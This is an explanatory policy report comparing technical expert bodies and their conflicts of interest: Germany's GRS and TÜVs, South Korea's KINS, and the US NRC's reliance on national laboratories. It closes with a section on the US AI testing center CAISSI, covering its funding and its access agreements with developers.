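The federal government owns 46.15 percent of GRS, according to GRS's *Corporate Governance Bericht 2025* (2026). The TÜVs together own another 46 percent, and the states of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia own about 4 percent each. The public owners together have a majority, but the federal government alone does not. A state secretary from the environment ministry chairs the supervisory board, and her deputy runs TÜV SÜD's energy business. GRS pays its staff under the TÜVs' collective agreements, and its *Profil 2026* (2026) lists the TÜVs as both clients and owners.

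This becomes a problem when the federal ministry doubts a state's decision. The state will usually have relied on a TÜV, and the ministry will usually ask GRS, which then has to judge the work of an organization that is one of its owners and may have a seat on its board. This shared interest is awkward because the ministry needs a sound opinion to use its power to overrule a state effectively.

The TÜVs' other business raises a separate concern. A company that runs nuclear plants may also need its gas turbines or pressure vessels tested, and a TÜV that wants this work has a reason to avoid displeasing the company. The state commissions and pays the expert, then recovers a reasonable fee from the operator, so the operator cannot choose the expert or withhold payment. But it can still give the same TÜV other work, so BMUKN claims too much when it concludes that this arrangement prevents the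 operator from influencing the assessment.

The experts' contracts also require them to be impartial and independent of the operators' economic interests. Nobody may give them instructions on technical matters, and the authority knows their names. The states can bring in other experts, such as Physikerbüro Bremen or the Öko-Institut. The Reactor Safety Commission, a body of unpaid specialists, advises the federal ministry and publishes its opinions. But some of its members come from industry and the expert organizations, so it is not a full outside check on them.

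Under its own rules for work abroad, GRS turns down assessments that would conflict with its work for the federal government. It works for operators and manufacturers of nuclear power plants only in exceptional cases, and only if the responsible regulator agrees.

Conflicts of interest can arise in Germany too, especially over waste. BGE is turning the Konrad mine in Lower Saxony into a repository, and it hired GRS to check the project against current science. GRS found that the 1986 long-term safety analysis had assumed a layer of limestone would hold back radioactive iodine, which newer data did not support. Without that assumption, the calculated concentration of iodine in the groundwater near the surface was about eight times higher. GRS recommended dropping the assumption, evidently an unwelcome finding for a paying client. But BASE, which is due to take over the licensing of Konrad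 when the repository opens, is also a client of GRS. Under the IAEA's rules, the GRS specialists who worked for BGE should stay out of any review that BASE orders. The conflict is milder because BGE is a state company with no private profit at stake.

There is a similar overlap in research funding. A unit of GRS administers the environment ministry's program for reactor safety research, and GRS researchers received €13.2 million from the ministry's research funding in 2025. This is a clear conflict of interest unless ministry officials decide on GRS's applications themselves.

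IAEA reviewers returned to Germany in October 2023 to follow up a 2019 review. According to BMUKN, they found that the authorities had carried out all six recommendations and almost all 25 suggestions. The improvements BMUKN lists concern more uniform supervision, training and emergency planning, not the ownership of GRS.

### After the last reactors closed

Germany shut down its last three power reactors on 15 April 2023. It had operated 36 since 1961, and Nuclear Engineering International reported after the shutdown that 28 were being decommissioned, five were waiting for a decommissioning license and three had been fully removed. The regulators still had work to do, but the reactors that an expert body specializing in reactor accidents knew best had all closed.

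| GRS | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at year's end | 399 | 393 | 373 | 364 | 354 |
| Revenue (€ million) | 50.6 | 51.8 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 47.1 |
| Hours worked for clients (thousand) | 421 | 425 | 411 | 393 | 378 |
| Foreign share of revenue | 8.6% | 7.2% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 6.6% |

GRS lost 11 percent of its staff in these four years, a steady decline that began before the last plants closed. Its revenue was €53.9 million in 2020, according to GRS's *Geschäftsbericht 2024* (2025). The environment ministry cut GRS's funding by about €6 million a year from 2025. GRS had expected the cut and reduced its staff in stages. It gave up one of its three floors in Berlin and wants to rent a third less space in Braunschweig and Garching.

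Because of tax law, a further cut in research grants could also force GRS to do fewer paid assessments. To keep its non-profit status, GRS must receive more than half of its income as public grants for its own research. The share was 54.4 percent in 2025, but as of March 2026 the work planned for 2026 came to only 50.7 percent. If revenue stays at its 2025 level, that leaves a margin of about €0.7 million. Once grant cuts have used up the margin, GRS has to turn down a euro of paid assessments for every further euro of grants it loses. GRS warns that extensive job cuts and a loss of expertise would then be unavoidable.

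GRS expects less demand for assessments of German reactors and more for advice on dismantling plants and storing waste. It also examines reactors abroad where an accident could affect Germany. When other countries consult Germany about the environmental effects of their nuclear plans, GRS drafts opinions for the state authorities. Recent opinions covered longer operation of two Finnish reactors at Olkiluoto and a small reactor planned at Temelín in the Czech Republic.

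GRS has also compared the French EPR2 with the older EPR, which France and Germany developed together. It found that the new version had dropped German features, such as the division of the reactor building into two zones. The EPR2 has fewer parallel safety systems, so operators can no longer maintain them while the reactor is running, but it has a wider variety of cooling and emergency power supplies. Germany has no vote on these reactors, but its officials can raise such points with their French counterparts. When the two countries' joint commission on nuclear safety met in July 2026, the French side now came from ASNR, while GRS still belonged to the German delegation, as BMUKN's *52nd meeting of the French-German commission on safety issues in nuclear installations* (2026) records.

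Foreign clients have not replaced the lost work so far. GRS reports growing demand abroad, but its foreign revenue fell from about €5.9 million in 2020 to about €3.1 million in 2025. Because Germany has given up nuclear power, GRS's own rules bar it from working in countries that have not made a final decision to use it, and from doing anything that would make a nuclear program possible in a new country.

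GRS ranks the loss of know-how as its top risk. Young specialists see fewer careers in reactor safety in a country without power reactors, and GRS has to compete for them internationally. It argues that Germany still needs them because 413 reactors are operating in 34 countries, and Germany can influence international safety rules only if it has people who understand them. GRS has an obvious interest in making this argument, which does not show how many specialists are enough. But the German case shows that a country can't simply keep its expertise in reserve. GRS's experts need new projects to maintain their skills, and someone has to pay for those projects even though no German reactor needs them.

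### South Korea's small commission and large institute

South Korea set up its Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC) in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident. It is an independent government agency that licenses nuclear plants, regulates their safety and prepares for emergencies. A 2025 government reorganization gave a new ministry responsibility for building and running reactors, but licensing stayed with the commission, according to the Korean Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Power in Korea*.

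Three public bodies support South Korea's Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC). The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS) reviews and inspects plants, and the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC) works on security and nonproliferation. The third, the Korea Foundation of Nuclear Safety (KoFONS), is smaller. An NSSC brochure (2019) gives their staff numbers at the end of 2018.

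| Body | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NSSC | 155 | 18% |
| KINS | 553 | 64% |
| KINAC | 106 | 12% |
| KoFONS | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 861 | 100% |

The NSSC describes all 861 as working full-time on nuclear safety regulation. The commission's own 155 staff, who also had to staff its offices at the plants, made up less than a fifth of that total. KINS has probably grown since, because RCARO's *Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS)* (2023), a directory entry by an Asian office for nuclear cooperation, lists 626 employees.

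Two recent cases show how the bodies share the work. The operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, applied in August 2020 for a license to run Saeul 3, a new 1,400-megawatt reactor. KINS reviewed its safety. A council of up to 15 experts from different fields then held ten rounds of preliminary review before the case went to the commission, according to the NSSC. The commission followed much the same procedure for Kori 3 and 4, two 1980s reactors that the operator wanted to run for ten years beyond their 40-year design life. According to the NSSC, KINS reviewed their safety for about six months, an advisory committee examined the case, and the commission itself then reviewed the operator's report.

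The commission thus decides after KINS has done most of the analysis. KINS also influences the criteria, because its reviewers work from its own regulatory and review guidelines, part of a body of technical standards that runs to more than 10,000 pages. In March 2026 the commission received a plan to bring these guidelines under the legal framework of the Nuclear Safety Act, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Nuclear Safety Regulatory Technical Standards, Over 10,000 Pages, to Be Revised* (2026). The plan is sensible because a commission with few reviewers of its own gains more control by approving the criteria than by trying to repeat KINS's calculations.

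Outsiders often treat KINS as part of the regulator. When an IAEA team reviewed South Korea in December 2014, it met at KINS's headquarters in Daejeon, and the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Extended Follow-Up Report* lists KINS under the heading "Regulatory body". RCARO's entry for KINS classifies it as both a regulatory body and a technical expert organization. A later IAEA team praised the close cooperation between the commission, KINS and KINAC, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA, "South Korea's Nuclear Safety Level is High"*. Close cooperation does not show whether the commission could overrule KINS on a technical question.

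### Advice on request and delegated tasks

In Germany, an authority commissions an expert to work on a plant, decides what the expert will examine, and can choose someone else next time. In South Korea, the law assigns reviews and inspections to KINS, so the commission would need new legislation to give them to another body. The German TÜVs come closest to KINS in practice, because their framework agreements keep them at the plants almost permanently. The law would allow a state to drop its TÜV, but the state would lose years of knowledge about the plant.

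GRS and KINS do different jobs, although their staffing ratios are similar. GRS has nearly four employees for each of the roughly 94 federal officials who work on matters under the Convention, and KINS had about three and a half for each employee of the Korean commission. In 2015 GRS spent a far larger share of its budget on research than KINS did. If GRS closed, the federal ministry would lose most of its technical knowledge, but the German states could go on licensing and inspecting with the TÜVs. Without KINS, South Korea would have to stop licensing reactors until it had found several hundred reviewers and inspectors elsewhere.

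## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the national laboratories

The United States has no counterpart to GRS or KINS. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors with its own staff, but it gets much of its research, its computer codes and some specialist reviews from the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Contractors such as universities and engineering companies run nearly all of them. None of the laboratories works mainly for the NRC, and some now also test AI models for the government. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, also develops reactors, runs nuclear sites and promotes nuclear power, and the NRC has to stay independent of these interests.

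### The split of 1975

Until January 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Critics argued that no agency could do both properly, and Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Its regulatory staff became the NRC. Its laboratories and promotional work went to a new energy research agency, and the laboratories passed to the Department of Energy when Congress created it in 1977.

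The NRC became independent but lost control of the people and test facilities that had supplied its technical knowledge. The 1974 act therefore encouraged it to give the laboratories work without competition, as Callan wrote in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (1998). For more than 20 years, the laboratories provided most of the NRC's research and technical assistance.

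Congress's audit office examined the arrangement in *NRC's Use of Consultants, Contractors, and the National Laboratories* (1979). It found that the NRC spent more than half its budget on outside goods and services, and that about 86 percent of this spending went to the laboratories for research and technical assistance. At least 43 percent of the NRC's budget therefore went to laboratories that another agency owned. The auditors thought the NRC's controls were too weak to ensure good work at a reasonable price. They also found that the NRC had poor reasons for awarding some contracts without competition and monitored contractors' work weakly.

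### What the NRC spends now

The laboratories' share of the NRC's budget is not easy to find. The table gives the agency's budget for 2026 and its request for 2027, from the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* for fiscal year 2027.

| Program | 2026 budget ($ million) | 2026 FTE | 2027 request ($ million) | 2027 FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 502.3 | 1,698 | 460.7 | 1,582 |
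| Materials and waste | 141.4 | 463 | 132.4 | 419 |
| Corporate support | 309.0 | 574 | 285.0 | 542 |
| Inspector general | 18.8 | 68 | 14.2 | 63 |
| Total | 971.5 | 2,802 | 892.3 | 2,606 |

The dollar figures combine salaries, contracts and travel, so they do not show the laboratories' share. G2Xchange's *Rolling fiscal year totals from USAspending*, a contract tracker, puts the NRC's awards at about $115 million over one fiscal year. But this total probably leaves out most laboratory work, because federal contract data do not normally include agreements between agencies.

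The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010) has the best figures on the laboratories. In July 2009, the NRC had 186 active agreements with them, worth about $365 million in total.

| NRC office | Agreements | Total value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Research | 119 | 151.5 |
| New Reactors | 11 | 147.2 |
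| Nuclear Reactor Regulation | 31 | 28.3 |
| Federal and State Materials | 8 | 17.3 |
| Security and Incident Response | 10 | 9.4 |
| Material Safety and Safeguards | 4 | 9.2 |
| International Programs | 3 | 2.3 |
| Total | 186 | 365.1 |

These values cover the whole life of each agreement, and 158 of the 186 agreements ran for between one and five years. If the average was four years, the laboratories earned about $90 million a year from the NRC, or roughly 9 percent of a budget that had just passed $1 billion. If the average was three years, the share was about 12 percent. Both shares are far below the 43 percent of the 1970s, probably in part because the NRC paid for very large experiments in that decade, such as LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho where researchers tested what happens when the cooling fails.

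The Office of New Reactors had only 11 agreements, but they averaged $13 million each, ten times the average for the research office. Companies had recently sent the NRC many applications for new reactors, and the laboratories supplied many of the extra reviewers. Most of those reactors were never built. The NRC could let the agreements run out, which is much easier than dismissing staff.

### How a laboratory gets work

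Work for a laboratory starts with a project manager in one of the NRC's offices. The manager writes a statement of work, which lists the tasks and what the laboratory must deliver, and a justification for choosing a laboratory over a private company. NRC rules accept five reasons, and the manager must cite at least one:

- a unique combination of technical skills
- special facilities or equipment
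- patents or confidential information that the work requires
- knowledge from earlier work that another contractor would need a long time to acquire
- urgency

The associate competition advocate, a colleague in the same office, reviews the justification. The laboratory sends a proposal and discloses any interests that might conflict with the work, and the NRC's lawyers advise on doubtful cases. The office director then approves the agreement. In 2010, projects worth $1 million or more also needed the NRC chairman's written approval. The project manager then monitors the work, checks the costs and closes the agreement.

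Some agreements are small and specific, such as the NRC's *Nuclear Data Assessment for Advanced Reactors*, which gave Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee about a year from September 2019 to do the assessment. The form has fields for whether the NRC can recover the cost in fees and, if so, the file number of the application. A company that applies for a license may therefore pay for the laboratory's hours, much as a German operator pays for the TÜV's. The NRC plans to recover $756 million of its $892 million budget request for 2027 from the companies it regulates.

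Other agreements are open-ended. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State had one from 1997, under which it prepared environmental reviews whenever an operator asked to extend a reactor's license. The laboratories have also trained NRC staff, maintained databases of faults at power plants and run the examinations for reactor operators, according to Callan.

The NRC usually receives a laboratory's work as a report, and it publishes many of these reports in a numbered series. Reports by its own staff carry the code NUREG, and those by contractors and laboratories carry NUREG/CR. The NRC prints a notice that the contractors' views are not necessarily its own and that binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licenses and orders. A laboratory's finding therefore has no legal force until the NRC acts on it.

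The clogged sump filter is a real example. Around 2001 the NRC asked Los Alamos National Laboratory whether debris could block the filters in American pressurized water reactors. The researchers concluded that it could at many plants. In 2004 the NRC told all operators of these reactors to reassess their filters, and most of them installed much larger ones. Los Alamos supplied the evidence, but the NRC had to argue with the operators about the findings for years afterward.

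### MELCOR, from funding to licensing

The NRC also pays the laboratories for computer codes. The best known is MELCOR, which simulates accidents that melt the reactor core. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico has developed it for the NRC since the early 1980s. MELCOR does about the same job as GRS's package AC². The user divides the plant into volumes connected by flow paths, and the code calculates how the water boils away, when the fuel overheats and melts, how much hydrogen forms, how far the containment pressure rises and how much radioactive material escapes.

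Sandia's developers compare MELCOR's results with experiments and with the accident at Three Mile Island. Some of the most useful experiments took place abroad, such as the Phébus tests in southern France, in which IRSN and its partners melted bundles of fuel in a research reactor. Foreign regulators and institutes can use MELCOR if they join an NRC research program, and they report errors and supply data in return. In one laboratory agreement, the NRC set aside $990,000 to distribute its scientific software and data to users.

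When a company asks the NRC to certify a new design for a large reactor, it has to describe how the plant would behave in a severe accident. Applicants have usually done this with MAAP, a code that belongs to the industry's research institute. The NRC's staff, or a contractor, builds a MELCOR model of the plant from the applicant's data and simulates a few of the most important accidents. If, for example, the reactor vessel fails two hours earlier in MELCOR than in MAAP, the reviewers send the applicant formal questions. The applicant can correct its model, defend it, or show that the difference does not matter for safety. The staff explain in their safety evaluation how they resolved the point, and the NRC decides on the application. Sandia has no say in the decision, but without its MELCOR code the reviewers would have little more than the applicant's own calculation to rely on.

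The check is weaker if the applicant also uses MELCOR, because any error in the code then affects both analyses. NuScale, which designed the first small modular reactor that the NRC certified, used MELCOR for its own severe accident analysis.

Sandia also used MELCOR to calculate how much radioactive material a damaged core would release, and in 2023 the NRC put the results into its guidance on the releases that operators should assume when they calculate doses. The NRC has paid to extend the code to gas-cooled and molten salt reactors as well, but it wants to spend less on developing rules, methods and other groundwork for advanced reactors. It requested $14.7 million for this work for 2027, down from $19.4 million in 2026.

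### The department as applicant

Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who wants to do technical work for the NRC to disclose organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other work or clients that could bias their advice. The NRC may go ahead only if it finds a conflict unlikely or concludes that the work is in the national interest despite one. In the second case, the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior official below the commissioners, can sign a waiver, and the NRC must limit the conflict as far as possible.

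This law applies to particular interests, so the NRC does not consider a laboratory biased about a commercial reactor simply because the Department of Energy wants more reactors built. Callan, then executive director, listed research on commercial power reactors among the work that generally raised no conflict. This is a generous view of the department's double role, because a laboratory that depends on the department for most of its income has some reason not to embarrass a nuclear program the department supports, even if it has no stake in the plant under review.

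In the 1990s the NRC had a more immediate worry, because the department had started to apply for licenses itself. It wanted to store the melted fuel from Three Mile Island in Idaho and to take over a store of spent fuel in Colorado. In November 1997 the two agencies also agreed on a two-year pilot project in which the NRC would simulate regulating six to ten of the department's sites. If Congress then gave the NRC real authority over the department, every laboratory would belong to an agency the NRC regulated. Callan's paper, SECY-98-003, concluded that in that case no laboratory could review the department's applications. Without a waiver, a laboratory also could not help the NRC interpret a rule for anyone else if the department was subject to the same rule.

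His staff considered four ways out.

| Option | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Go on granting waivers | Needs no new law; keeps the laboratories' staff and facilities available | Frequent waivers make the conflict rules less credible, and some cases might not qualify |
| Ask Congress to redefine a conflict | More freedom to use the laboratories | Congress might see no need; the NRC might look less independent |
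| Found or expand a research center of the NRC's own | The experts work for the NRC, which controls what they do for others | Takes years and a long financial commitment; hard to keep rarely needed specialists busy |
| Direct part of a laboratory as if it belonged to the NRC | Skilled staff under the NRC's control | The department might refuse to give up control; hard to gather such varied skills in one place |

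Cost was a strong argument against replacing the laboratories. Hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material by remote control, would alone cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Callan's staff still thought a dedicated center was the best solution as long as the department held only a few licenses. If the NRC's authority over the department grew much wider, they expected to need a new law.

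The NRC then looked for other experts. The staff listed 28 technical areas in which a wider role for the NRC would create conflicts, and in 1998 they invited companies and universities to describe what they could do. Travers reported in the follow-up paper, *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (SECY-99-043, 1999), that 72 replied. The staff found capable alternatives in 24 areas. The other four were digital control systems, fire protection, radiation damage and the behavior of nuclear fuel, all central to reactor safety.

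In seven of the 24 areas with a capable company or university, every such source had a possible conflict of its own, so at most 17 of the 28 areas had a suitable source with no apparent conflict. In criticality safety, the prevention of accidental chain reactions, all the companies that replied could do the work, but all had a significant potential conflict because they had worked so much at Department of Energy sites. The department employs so many nuclear specialists, directly and through contracts, that experts outside its laboratories may still be under its influence. The alternatives for waste disposal were mostly firms with fewer than 100 employees, and a single NRC project could have occupied one of them completely.

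Travers, who had succeeded Callan, proposed keeping the existing waivers. He mentioned that the NRC could have alternatives ready by contracting with several firms at once or by expanding its own research center. Neither became urgent, because Congress never gave the NRC general authority over the department's facilities.

In these papers, Callan's staff saw no viable alternative to the laboratories for future updates of RASCAL, a code that estimates radiation doses during an emergency, because Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge employed the leading experts. On 30 September 2026 the NRC awarded a $235,000 contract for work on RASCAL and related tools to a private firm, Renaissance Code Development, according to GovChime's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), a page that tracks federal contracts. The award suggests that expertise concentrated in a laboratory can move elsewhere within a generation.

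### The center in Texas

The NRC already had its own research center because of an earlier conflict of interest involving the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the department responsible for building a repository for highly radioactive waste and the NRC responsible for licensing it. The department controlled the laboratories and paid the best-qualified ones to work on the repository, so they could not also review it. Private companies had a similar conflict, because the NRC's contractors were winning larger contracts from the department. The NRC expected the whole process to take 20 to 25 years and feared that a licensing board would judge any conflict of interest among its advisers strictly.

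The NRC therefore set up the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses in 1987 at the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit research organization in San Antonio. The center is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run center with a long-term government sponsor and limits on its work for others. Most of the national laboratories are also FFRDCs, but the Department of Energy sponsors them. The NRC sponsors the San Antonio center and can veto outside work that might cause a conflict of interest. According to Callan, the center attracted top graduates at first and later leading experts.

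The Texas center is the closest American equivalent to GRS, but only on one subject. Its main task was Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only site Congress allowed the department to study after 1987. The department applied for a license in 2008. The Obama administration then tried to withdraw the application, and the NRC stopped its review until a federal court ordered it to continue. In January 2015 the NRC's staff completed the safety evaluation, to which the center had contributed for years. They found that the design met most of the safety requirements but advised against approving construction because the department did not yet have the rights to the land and water it needed. The application has not advanced since. The NRC's budget for high-level waste is zero, and it spent $6,000 in that area in 2025.

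The NRC had begun to use the center for other work long before that. It sent the Texas center the review of the Three Mile Island fuel store and other tasks for which the laboratories had a conflict of interest. But the center's charter covered waste, and federal procurement rules limit what an agency may add to such a charter, so the center could not replace the laboratories on reactors. The White House's procurement office also discourages agencies from founding or greatly expanding FFRDCs.

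The institute has remained an NRC contractor. Defense Department auditors questioned none of its 2023 costs, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2025. Because the institute is a general research organization with government and industrial clients, it could survive a collapse in one field more easily than GRS. The NRC's summary budget does not show the center's present size or cost.

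A center of this kind works well against conflicts of interest, but it is a poor way to keep experts ready for future needs, because its sponsor has to predict decades ahead which subject will matter. The NRC chose nuclear waste, and the government no longer wanted the repository by the time NRC staff finished the safety evaluation.

### What the auditors found in 2010

The inspector general's 2010 audit tested how the system worked day to day by examining a random sample of 37 laboratory agreements. The files for 35 of them showed that NRC staff had considered conflicts of interest. Six agreements had a potential conflict. Project managers obtained waivers for three and resolved the other three. The auditors concluded that the NRC followed the conflict rules consistently.

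They were much less satisfied with the reasons for choosing a laboratory. Of the 38 justifications in the sample, 20 were weak or inadequate. One manager had argued that only a particular laboratory could survey new technology for control systems, which many organizations could have done. Another had cited a workshop for radioactive metal, although private companies have such workshops too. Thirty-two of the files contained no evidence that anyone had seriously considered a private company. Managers often named one of the five permitted reasons and gave no further explanation.

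The auditors also described 18 kinds of laboratory work to the executives of one private research organization, who were confident that their organization could do 12 of them. The auditors admitted that this is thin evidence, since a company has an incentive to sound confident, but it suggests that the NRC should have asked whether private organizations could do the work.

Nearly 80 percent of the agreements were below the $1 million limit, so nobody outside the office that wanted the work had reviewed them. The NRC also did not receive the audits of the laboratories' spending. Eight such audits for 2004 to 2007 had questioned about $11 million in costs, of which $8.4 million was still unresolved. Neither the auditors nor the NRC could tell how much of this concerned the NRC.

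These findings concern price and fairness to competitors, and the auditors did not find that the laboratories had done bad work. But weak justifications also matter for the NRC's role as an informed customer, because a manager who cannot explain why only one laboratory can do a job will find it hard to judge whether that laboratory did it well. The most common kind of dependence may also be the hardest to end, because once a laboratory has written a code, its accumulated knowledge becomes a valid reason to keep giving it contracts.

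The inspector general made seven recommendations. The main ones were to look for private alternatives before choosing a laboratory, document the reasons fully, have the contracts division check every justification, and ask the Department of Energy for its audits. The NRC's managers agreed with the findings and recommendations. In January 2012 they issued a new edition of the directive on laboratory work, which still covered only work by the Department of Energy (NRC, 2012). Another edition, issued in July 2017, extended the directive to work by other federal agencies (NRC, 2017).

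New rules do not prove that managers changed their habits. The complaint about work awarded without competition was the same in 1979 and 2010, which suggests that the earlier audit had little lasting effect. In 2025 the inspector general found similar problems with the NRC's research grants to universities. Research staff had acted as grants officers without being appointed, nobody had asked for documents supporting equipment purchases, and about $1.2 million remained unused in old grants.

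### The executive order and the staff losses

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and guidance. The NRC had nine months to propose new rules and has 18 months, until November 2026, to finish them. The order also requires fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and a reorganization of the agency.

The NRC has had to do this while losing people. Trump fired one of its commissioners in June 2025, and another, Annie Caputo, announced her resignation in July. Axios (2025) also reported that month that the commission had taken on a staff member from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. The NRC told senators in written answers that summer that it planned no involuntary staff cuts (*August Senate EPW Request*). But in May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate hearing that the NRC had lost 510 employees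 in 16 months, including many senior executives and subject experts, and had hired 59 (Bloomberg Law, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026).

The net loss of 451 people is about a sixth of the staff. The NRC can't replace them quickly because hiring takes an average of 148 days, and a third of its employees could already retire, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. An administration official said in November 2025 that the NRC would have to grow to license the reactors the president wanted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* (2025). The 2027 budget request instead has 196 fewer full-time positions than the year before.

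In principle, the laboratories could fill such a gap, as they did in 2009. But the NRC's request also cuts funding for reactor research, which pays for much of the laboratory work. Meanwhile, the research office takes over technical training from the personnel department, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026). The change is part of the reorganization that the NRC announced in February 2026, its largest since 1987 according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026). Putting training next to research is sensible, provided enough experienced people are left to teach.

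Outside experts cannot make up for every kind of loss, either, because somebody at the NRC still has to notice what is missing from an application. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2025 to March 2026 describes a case in which staff let some plants test certain safety valves every six years instead of every two. These valves keep high-pressure reactor water out of weaker pipes. The staff had not asked why the application contained no risk information, and they did not properly explain why they were abandoning a position the NRC had held for decades. The inspector general found no immediate danger and no breach of the NRC's formal risk goals, and there is no evidence that staff losses caused the lapse. But no laboratory could have prevented it, because nobody at the NRC realized there was a question to ask.

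The inspector general also found in 2025 that the NRC does not adequately track its employees' qualifications, and so may not notice which ones it lacks. In October 2026, Congress's audit office recommended that the NRC measure whether its hiring meets its needs and finish a workforce planning tool by early 2027, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization*.

### Reviews by the Energy Department

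Executive Order 14300 also directs the NRC to create a faster route for approving reactor designs that the Energy or Defense Department has tested and found safe. The NRC should review only the new risks that come with commercial use, and not revisit risks the other department has already addressed. Another order issued the same day directed the Energy Department to let companies build test reactors under the department's authority, without an NRC license.

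The department has started to use this authority. In June 2026 its Idaho office approved a preliminary safety analysis by Oklo, a small-reactor developer, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026). The department has also announced exemptions from detailed environmental review for advanced reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission launches reorganisation*.

There is a reasonable case for the faster route. The department has overseen reactors at its own sites for decades, its laboratory staff know the new designs well, and a second full review of the same evidence would take up the time of specialists who are already scarce. Data from a reactor that has run is also better evidence than a calculation.

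The objection is that the Department of Energy is not a neutral reviewer. It wants American nuclear capacity to grow from around 100 gigawatts in 2025 to 400 by 2050, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. It is helping industry raise the output of existing reactors, lending money to restart closed ones and supporting plans for ten large new ones. Its request for 2027 would raise spending on facilities at Idaho National Laboratory by 11 percent, while the NRC's budget would fall by 8 percent, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

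When Sandia runs MELCOR for the NRC, the NRC sets the task and can reject the result. On the new route, the Energy Department sets the task, judges the result and passes its conclusion to the NRC, which has orders not to reopen it. Congress separated the promoter of nuclear power from its regulator in 1974 to prevent this. Much will depend on how the NRC decides which risks the department has already dealt with. To decide this sensibly, its staff would need to understand the department's reviews almost as well as the people who wrote them.

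## How the US government tests AI models and who does the work

No federal agency licenses AI models, so companies can release them without asking the government. Officials who test the models have no general power to act on what they find. The Commerce Department runs the main testing center. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, has also been responsible for a classified test of how well models can hack. Private companies and some of the national laboratories that work for the NRC help with the testing.

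### A testing center without a regulator

The center was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards for industry.

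An AI model evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, mainly those related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign models for backdoors (hidden functions that an attacker can trigger) and helps NIST write voluntary standards. It cannot approve or block a model, or demand access to one. If CAISSI found that a new model gave useful advice on making nerve agents, it could tell the company and other agencies, but the company would decide what to do about it.

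CAISSI is therefore something like a technical support organization without a regulator. It also has to support the industry whose products it tests. NIST calls it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and expects it to resist burdensome foreign regulation and help American standards dominate. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center, including the spread of AI through the US economy, competition with China and the secure deployment of American AI. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar mix of roles. The conflict matters less at CAISSI because it makes no binding decisions, but a center that promotes American models has some reason to play down their faults in public.

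The center's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones under Biden. Those agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but they did not make the results public and left out the other leading companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The center also helps evaluate AI systems that the government may purchase, under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, and it has a research agreement with a non-profit called OpenMined, according to NIST.

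The center says it has done more than 40 evaluations. This number is hard to interpret because an evaluation can be an afternoon's run of a standard test or several months of work by specialists. NIST's published results include assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI can test such models without the developer's help and owes the developer no confidentiality. Its tests of unreleased American models depend on the companies' cooperation, and outsiders see much less of that work.

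### Money and people

The center received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) uses a starting figure of $11 million, and the think tank IFP puts the operational budget at $15 million. These figures may cover different things, but even the highest is less than 2 percent of the NRC's budget.

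NIST requested $28 million for the center for fiscal year 2027, with the extra money going to testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to the analysis of Chinese models. The administration evidently gave the center priority, since the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by about 14 percent, to $729 million. On 8 November 2026, La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story by Garance Burke, still put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent, so Congress had apparently not provided the increase by then. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million.

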